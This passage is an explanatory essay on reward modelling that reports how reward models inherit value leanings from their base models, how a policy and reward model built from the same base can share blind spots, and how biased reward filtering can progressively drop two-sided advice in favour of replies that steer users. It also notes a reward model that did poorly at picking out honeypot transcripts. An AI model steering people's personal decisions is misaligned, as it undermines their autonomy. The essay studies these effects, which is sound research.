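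To find the source of the difference, Christian and colleagues compared the language models themselves. Solving the KL-optimum formula for the reward gives the reward that would turn one model, π₁, into another, π₂. Up to a constant for each prompt, this reward is β log(π₂ / π₁).

The raw ratio of the two models' probabilities can be huge for words that neither model would ever produce, so the researchers weighted its logarithm by the average of the two probabilities. By this measure, the reward that would turn a small Gemma chat model into a small Llama one is highest for "Freedom" and, apart from a formatting mark, lowest for "Love". "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models they tried. The two small models already differed in the same way after pretraining, before any chat training.

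Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both starting points, using the same comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed early in training but did not close. On another dataset, reducing the gap substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Even then, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen still had a distinct leaning.

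This may be because ordinary comparisons have little to do with freedom or love. Bhatia and colleagues found that the two replies in a typical pair express similar values, so the loss does little to change the reward model's initial leaning. When the comparisons don't favor either of two values, the reward model may still prefer one because of the base model it was built from.

These experiments scored single words and trained no policies, so they don't show how much an inherited leaning changes what a chatbot says. But even a small leaning could matter, since at β = 0.1 a reward gap of 0.139 points shifts the odds as much as a 4:1 preference learned from demonstrations.

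If the policy and the reward model come from the same base model, they may share its leanings. The reward score would then partly repeat the reference policy's preferences and strengthen them, whether good or bad, much as a typicality bias does.

Developers have a practical reason to use the same base anyway. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran PPO on one supervised model with 17 reward models. Most of the reasonably accurate ones produced similarly good policies, but results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different line of post-trained models than the policy, even if it scored well on their benchmark. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also found that the best reward model varies with the starting policy. Both papers measured general performance, but a developer who follows their results will tend to choose a reward model that shares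 the policy's blind spots.

### What follows for a developer

Data used outside the reward model might therefore improve the reward model too. A developer could train a model on documents and conversations about leaving decisions to the user, then build both the policy and the reward model from it. Malik and colleagues found that skills a model gains in post-training seem to carry over to a reward model built from it, and values could plausibly do the same. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, report that the base model and its pretraining data have more lasting effects on how a model balances competing values than the choice of feedback data or training method does.

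Nobody seems to have tested this with value documents, and the benefit isn't guaranteed. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that some post-training steps improve the reward models built afterwards and others make them worse. A reward model might also learn to recognise text about respecting people's decisions without giving higher scores to replies that respect them.

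In the other direction, a faulty reward model can remove the data that would have corrected it. Developers often use reward scores to decide which machine-written demonstrations to keep. If the scores are unrelated to steering, filtering doesn't change the proportions of steering and two-sided replies. But the scores may depend on a feature that correlates with steering. For example, two-sided replies may sound less decisive, and a reward model that scores decisive answers higher would then discard more of them.

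Suppose the filter passes 30% of two-sided replies and 60% of steering ones. Each round of filtering halves the ratio of two-sided to steering replies, so a collection that starts 80% two-sided ends up 67% two-sided. If the next model learns from that collection, writes new demonstrations in the same proportions and sends them through the same filter, the two-sided share falls to 50%, then to 33% after a third round. Anthropic's reward model was worse than an instructed judge at selecting honeypot transcripts, so production reward models can be poor filters for the data that matters most.

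A good score on a general benchmark is weak evidence that a reward model is unbiased. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) evaluated 27 reward models and found that the leading ones preferred sentences that contradict stereotypes about race and religion, but also preferred sentences that fit stereotypes about gender and profession. These tendencies nearly cancel when averaged, so the models look neutral. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tried prompting reward models to follow the preferences of particular groups and concluded that prompting alone could not overcome their biases.

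A more direct check is to have people write pairs of replies that differ only in the value at stake, without using the reward model to filter them. For the woman's question, even 20 such pairs on different family decisions would be informative, because a reward model that can't distinguish two-sided advice from steering would score the better reply higher in 15 or more of them only about 2% of the time.
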